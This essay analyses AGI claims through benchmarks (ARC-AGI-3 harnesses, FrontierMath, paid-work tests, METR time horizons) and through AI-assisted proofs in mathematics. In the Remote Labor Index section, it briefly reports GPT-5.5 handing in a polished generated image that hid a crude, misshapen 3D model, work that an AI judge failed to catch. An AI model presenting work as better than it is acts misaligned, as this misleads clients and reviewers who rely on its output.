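OpenAI's o3 scored so well on a benchmark test in December 2024 that some people immediately asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). Chollet said it hadn't, because o3 still failed a fair number of simple tasks, but he called its abilities "new territory". People disagreed about what the score meant, though nobody disputed the score itself, and they later had much the same argument about Astra.

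### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells instead of example pairs. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. A version of the mirror puzzle might open with half a pattern on the screen. The player would have to try clicking on things, notice that cells change colour, guess that the aim is symmetry and complete the pattern. Later levels would add new rules and combine them with the old ones.

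The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. By saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, the foundation means that some people solved each one, but a typical person would not finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it would score 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

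These rules make the percentages easy to misread. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline's efficiency on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

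The foundation changed the baseline soon after the release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original comparison, which measured models against the second-best of the ten players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first in that comparison with 0.37%. In the revised figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The best commercial models failed almost completely under both baselines, but their scores rose quickly over the next six months.

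| Date in 2026 | Model | Score with the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra's best score was 99.9%. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, had extended the trend and predicted that by the end of the year the best scores would be too close to the maximum to tell systems apart. With the adapter, this happened in September.

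This rise is good evidence for the sufficiency claim, partly because ARC Prize, which built the test, had written in its review of 2025 that AGI still needed new ideas and that it thought ARC-AGI-3 would need them too (ARC Prize, 2025). Unless OpenAI kept a new kind of training secret, refinements of known methods were enough to pass the test.

### What the adapter remembers

Suppose a model is playing the mirror game. With either harness, each move has four steps:

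1. The harness sends the model the current picture and a record of the game so far.
2. The model reasons privately. It might suspect that the aim is symmetry and plan its next four clicks.
3. The model replies with one action and any notes it wants to keep.
4. The game carries out the action, and the harness prepares the next request.

The Standard harness keeps the model's reply in the record but discards its private reasoning. If the model left its guess about symmetry out of the reply, it has to work out that guess again before the next click. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and sends it back to the model with the next request.

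Long games caused a further problem because, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes, the foundation's harness in July deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 pictures. The adapter instead uses compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

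ARC Prize published Astra's scores on its semi-private games at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, saved reasoning can't explain most of the adapter's gain at the "none" setting, and the handling of long histories must matter a great deal. The published scores don't separate the two effects.

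### Does the memory belong to the system?

Business Standard compares the adapter's memory to that of the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A score without this memory therefore measures the models in a setup that OpenAI's customers don't normally use.

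Chollet accepts much of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He allows general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs and leaves the note-taking to the model. A person with amnesia could still play these games by taking good notes. If Astra loses more than a third of the available score when it has to choose its own notes, it may be bad at predicting which information it will need later, which is a real weakness in a worker.

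Scores with adapters are also hard to compare fairly between companies, because each company manages memory differently and the scores reflect the whole package, not just the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. The fair comparison, without the adapter, is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

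For deciding whether AGI has arrived, it makes more sense to count the memory, because it is part of the system people can use and its only information about a game is what the model has seen and worked out for itself. This reasoning doesn't apply to a harness that contains human advice. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games, and so supplied much of the intelligence themselves. With the harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without it.

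Counting the adapter's memory doesn't make it continual learning, however, because the model's weights stay the same throughout.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

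Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so that trial isn't a fair comparison.

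Counting actions also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra a major milestone but does not call it AGI, mainly because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have a narrow format and their rules and goals are fixed. In a real job, the same action can have a different result on another day, and a worker may have to decide which goal is worth pursuing. ARC Prize had already warned when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI.

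These reasons are convincing because the definition refers to any skill. Astra learned one broad class of games very efficiently, which removes an important reason to doubt that it is AGI, but many other skills remain untested.

### Mathematics, expert questions and a flat average

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned so that models could not have seen them in training. In December 2024, o3 scored just over 25% on it; earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until the day it announced o3. The funding doesn't show that o3's score was false, but it weakens trust in a test that depends on keeping its problems secret.

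On its launch page, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the test saturated. Few mathematicians could come close to Astra's score, so by this measure it is well beyond the human level in mathematics, but the test provides little evidence about whether it could do anything else.

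Models still had room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions from many fields. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. In November 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claimed 71.3% on a variant called HLE-Diamond, but scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

A 35-point gap is limited evidence against AGI, because no human has expert knowledge of every field. A model could fail this exam and still be as intelligent as a well-educated adult. Failing a game that untrained people can finish is stronger evidence against AGI. Some of the gap may also come from faulty questions, since correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key contains errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

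The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On the version OpenAI used at launch, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9, effectively a tie. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol on some component tests, including customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. But it made things up much less often on the company's knowledge test, where its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%.

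Astra made a huge advance on ARC-AGI-3 but almost none on the index's broad average. Both results can be right, because gains and losses on different tests can cancel out in an average. The index is useful evidence that Astra did not improve sharply in every ability. It is weaker evidence that progress had stopped, since the average depends on which tests the company includes and how it weights them.

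Those choices changed within days of the launch. The Next Web reports that, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis released a new version with harder tasks and more private questions. After another revision, on 7 September, the company put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1, which had been more than four points ahead on the old version. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scores 61, just behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra also scored 61 at launch, but on a different test.

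### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI also changed some of the numbers on Astra's launch page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from launch day with later ones.

| Figure | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
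| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. They complained that OpenAI had published hardly any details of its hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was less surprised, because the model version, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. Some changes also favoured Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points on a health benchmark.

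Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft that journalists received before the launch and 99.9% on the published page. These match ARC Prize's adapter scores at maximum and high effort, respectively. OpenAI probably switched to the highest score across the six effort settings, which would fit a note on the page that its scores are the highest at any effort.

Choosing the best result creates a small upward bias. If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best of six runs will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Small tests add more uncertainty. FrontierMath Tier 4 has just over 40 problems, so Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% was a matter of about four of them. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score p on n problems is

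√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 83%, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. The changes Forlini found are a good reason to ignore small leads on a company's own charts. But they don't explain Astra's far larger gain on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize measured itself.

### What a saturated test can support

Passing a test that ordinary people can pass may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. If every AGI would pass, a system that fails isn't AGI. Passing removes one reason for doubt, but it is weaker evidence of AGI the more often systems that aren't AGI would also pass.

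Suppose we start with a 10% belief that a system is AGI, and are sure that an AGI would pass a given benchmark test. A pass should raise our belief to 69% if a lesser system would have a 5% chance of passing, but only to 18% if it would have a 50% chance. Results on ARC-AGI suggest that a lesser system's chance isn't small, because models that hardly anyone calls AGI have done very well on the first two versions.

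The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* from October and November 2026 make this clear:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
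| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in two versions, Astra and Sol, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The list has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that doesn't separate the harnesses, so the near-perfect scores it shows may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Even so, Google and Anthropic both had models above 97% within about ten weeks of Astra's launch, so what OpenAI had done was not unique to it.

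In the bottom three rows, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves more than four-fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but makes almost no progress in the games. Its puzzle score is therefore a poor measure of its general ability to learn.

Training a model for a test can produce this kind of gap. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, check the answers with a program and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, the private test puzzles will resemble puzzles in the training data. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or the name of the test.

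ARC Prize tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to train for. It published only 25 games and kept another 110 private, with considerably different rules. Developers could still have trained models on thousands of similar games. OpenAI states that the adapter's settings don't specifically target the benchmark, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Astra's success came from a general ability to learn and how much from practice with similar games.

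A fixed test also samples only a few abilities. ARC-AGI-3, for example, involves no language, and people finish most of its games in minutes. A short puzzle test can predict a fair amount about a person because people's mental abilities tend to vary together. The table above shows that AI models' abilities vary together less reliably, even across tests from the same designers. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the ARC-AGI tests as diagnostic tools rather than as a definition of reasoning, which seems the right way to use them.

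### The objection that critics dismiss every test

People who think AGI has arrived might object that critics said language models couldn't solve ARC-AGI-1, then ARC-AGI-2, then ARC-AGI-3, and each time a model succeeded, decided that the test hadn't been enough. They might add that the tests are pointless if no result could change the critics' minds.

In December 2024, long before Astra, Chollet said that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, replacing a test after a model passes it is part of the method, because designers keep looking for such tasks until they can no longer find any.

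Nobody can prove that a task of this kind is impossible to create, and Chollet set no limit on how long designers should search before giving up. But his criterion does make failure to find new tasks count as evidence, and the search seems to be getting harder. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on it 16 months later. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if we count results that relied on the adapter's memory. Companies were probably also trying harder by then, so the shorter lifetimes aren't entirely due to more capable models.

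When models pass a test, critics should also give up the claim that models can't do what it measures. For example, someone who argued in early 2026 that language models can't work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game should now drop that argument, even if they have other reasons to doubt that AGI has arrived.

ARC Prize's next benchmark will show how seriously it takes Chollet's criterion. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI can improve itself. The results would be useful, but these tests wouldn't be easy for ordinary people, most of whom would fail them. If the next benchmark tests only abilities like these, a low score would not show that AI falls short of the human level, and the complaint about moving goalposts would be justified.

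## What real work and research show

A system could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 without ever producing anything a customer would buy. Several groups have therefore built tests from real paid work, which are more directly relevant to definitions of AGI that refer to jobs.

### Tests made from paid work

In OpenAI's GDPval, human raters compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, the professionals had 14 years of experience on average. In 2025 the raters preferred the work of the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases.

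How close the 47% result is to equality with the professionals depends on how ties are counted. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60% if ties counted as successes and 40% if they didn't, so 47% could be a little below equality or a little above it. The result is also old, and OpenAI's launch materials for Astra do not appear to include a GDPval score.

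Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whole freelance projects instead. They bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained judges compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

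In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the total of about $144,000, or 1.2%, so here too the share of work an AI can do depends on whether we count jobs or money. Many of the failures were basic. Nearly 18% of the submissions had problems such as corrupt or empty files, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

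The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| System | Share of projects completed | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some of this rise may come from a better harness. For the three newest models, the center allowed up to 24 hours per project, installed more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. It also gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed, and they predate Astra and Fable 5.1.

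The center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions, compared with the 6.3% that people had accepted. One architecture project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes many of the same skills as doing the project. AI systems are therefore poor at catching their own mistakes in the kinds of work they do badly.

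OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well a model can automate workflows. That is well above any score on the Remote Labor Index, but the two tests use different tasks and different standards of success.

### Why the tests disagree

GDPval suggests that AI was almost as good as professionals in 2025, while the Remote Labor Index suggests that it could do hardly any of their work. The results differ partly because the tests contain different work. Mazeika and colleagues, who made the Remote Labor Index, describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their test has far more design, video and 3D modelling, which are harder for current models.

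Windfall Trust adds that GDPval's instructions are detailed, whereas freelance briefs leave more unsaid. This difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the freelancers who supplied the briefs and files had completed the projects with the same information.

A model's score also depends on whether we count the requirements it meets or the tasks it completes acceptably. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of these requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

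The zero slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always make models look unable to finish any task.

Even whole freelance projects are simpler than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, which rules out tutoring and project management. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test called APEX-Agents are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. Low scores are easier to interpret, because a system that fails most of the freelance projects can't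 do most remote freelance work unaided. That counts against calling it AGI under any definition that requires such work.

### Long tasks and METR's time horizon

Longer jobs also give errors more opportunity to accumulate. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never repairs one, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

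0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that noticed and fixed half of its mistakes would get each step right 97.5% of the time and finish about 78% of jobs. To finish 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. A small improvement in reliability, or the ability to check its own work, can therefore help an agent finish many more long jobs.

METR measures how success depends on length. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which one can write as

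P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives 80% success. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours, and a customer who needed 99% reliability could hand over only tasks of up to about 7 minutes.

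METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours in May.

On the January figures, the 50% horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Grady and Sonya Huang had assumed a doubling time of seven months when they predicted that agents would work reliably for a full day by 2028. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so reaching that horizon two years early does not fulfil their prediction of reliable work.

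METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, the length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond those METR has tried, so the estimate depends on the assumed curve relating task length to success rate. Results on a few long tasks can also change the estimate a lot. If the set had only five long tasks, one extra success would raise the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. A figure such as "at least 16 hours" therefore shows that the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, but not by how much.

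Time horizons are also hard to apply outside software and similar technical work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. So accumulated errors can't be the main reason models fail on these projects. More often, the models lack a particular skill, such as operating a 3D design program well, so a model with a one-month time horizon in software could still be unable to do an afternoon's work for an architect.

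### More code and only slightly more software

If AI could do the work of programmers, we might expect a lot of new software by now. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

A gap like this can appear even when AI is excellent at writing code. Suppose that coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI lets developers do it 2.8 times as fast. The time needed for each release falls to

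0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the same developers can make 30% more releases. The other 64% of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, now limits them. These shares are invented to fit the result, and some of the extra code may simply have been poor. The lack of extra downloads has other possible causes too, since people have only so much use for new apps.

The reason people still do the remaining work matters to the question of AGI. A company may keep a human reviewer out of habit or for legal reasons even though AI could do the review just as well. But if AI can't do the review, it can't do the programmer's whole job, however fast it writes code.

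OpenAI's experience suggests that ability is part of the problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so if the agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40% without help. Slow adoption is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI has the expertise and a strong incentive to use its own models well.

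Robots can be able to do physical work but cost too much to be adopted. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, but that they compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Someone who defines AGI by ability can ignore the cost. Under OpenAI's charter, whether cost matters depends on whether a machine that does the same work for more money "outperforms" a person.

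Ability still limits robots too, since Anthropic adds that they can do most of these tasks only in limited settings. A robot that can move boxes in one carefully arranged warehouse may not be able to work in the one next door.

The freelance projects separate the two explanations better than economic statistics can. No regulator or cautious manager decides whether the AI may do the work, and the judges decide only whether the result is good enough. Most failures on the Remote Labor Index must therefore come from missing ability or an inadequate harness. Epoch's chart-making is a small example of what can happen once the ability is there. Its staff started using the model for that step soon after it became reliable enough.

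### OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem

The evidence from mathematics suggests almost the opposite. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so such a "blow-up" would mean the equations had stopped describing real fluids. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

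On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a fluid can blow up. In the solution, a smooth outside force sets a fluid moving from rest. A swirl forms and gets narrower and faster without limit, while its energy remains finite. The official problem accepts an example with an outside force, but the result leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

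An unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than Astra, found the proof. The successful group of about 10,000 copies exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the solution about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

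OpenAI's staff did not supply the mathematical argument, but they directed the work much as a human research director would. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

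The agents could also draw on earlier human work. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the outside force might be enough to make such equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach and used Anthropic's models to prove a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI says it began its own effort after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even a rumour is useful to researchers, because they learn from it that a problem may be within reach.

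OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to the result on the Euler equations with an outside force. It denies that its staff or agents saw their work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also points out that the proofs differ considerably.

Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and checking it. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the files, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the logic. People took longer to understand the proof. The paper is 166 pages long, and soon afterwards, in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising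 controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. The machine check is therefore evidence that the theorem is true, but the paper may contain a different argument from the one the kernel checked. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

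One spectacular success doesn't show how often a system succeeds. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group settled one problem, the success rate was about 9%, though this figure is very rough because some groups contain only partial progress and others may settle several problems. Many of the problems were open research problems, and a 9% success rate would be extraordinary for a human mathematician. A single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly every result, so this ability doesn't depend on 10,000 agents.

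Outsiders can't yet judge all of OpenAI's claims. On 26 October the company said its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. Until they or others confirm the proof, it is much weaker evidence of ability than the Navier–Stokes result.

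### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the result that led Musk to declare superintelligence. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these other points have a real part of ½. Their positions control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A computer can check the zeros one at a time, but there are infinitely many, so confirming Riemann's proposal requires a proof.

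In a four-page note, Alpöge described months of work with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of mathematical transformations and credits Claude with finding the right length for the series. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the length Claude suggested as the square root of a quantity X in the argument.

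Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial last steps and writes that it "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them may make no sense. The machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, so he published only the Lean code and promised to write a proper explanation later.

The Lean code for Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines, yet mathematicians and programmers needed only a day to gain confidence in it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, certified both the statement and the proof. The communities first had to check that the theorem in the code was the real Riemann hypothesis, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the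 hypothesis that experts had examined, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement.

Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Several independent programs also checked the exported proof, so a mistake in one was unlikely to let a false proof through. Two of these programs come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false argument.

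Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a detailed log of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The work also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every wider class of functions. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a few additional checks in Sutherland's log were still running on 22 November, but no completed check had found an error.

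The communities issued one joint statement, which two closely related organisations endorsed, though some headlines, such as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describe two separate confirmations. The stronger evidence is that anyone can repeat the checks, and many people did.

Understanding and formal recognition will take longer. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the methods, but on 25 November Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that there was still no complete human explanation. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the listing doesn't imply doubt about the proof.

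The certificate also doesn't show who did what. The communities' statement credits Alpöge without mentioning Claude, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge's account is therefore the main public evidence of Claude's part in the proof. He works for Anthropic and announced the result the day after the company's shares began trading, though he says a cynical reading of the timing is wrong. But mathematicians normally want credit for the hardest steps, so his admission that he doesn't fully understand them makes it more believable that Claude found them.

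If the account is right, a specialist and Claude share the credit for the proof. Alpöge chose the approach and had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. Nobody has reported what Claude would have done if someone without his training had asked it to prove the hypothesis.

### Research without a proof checker

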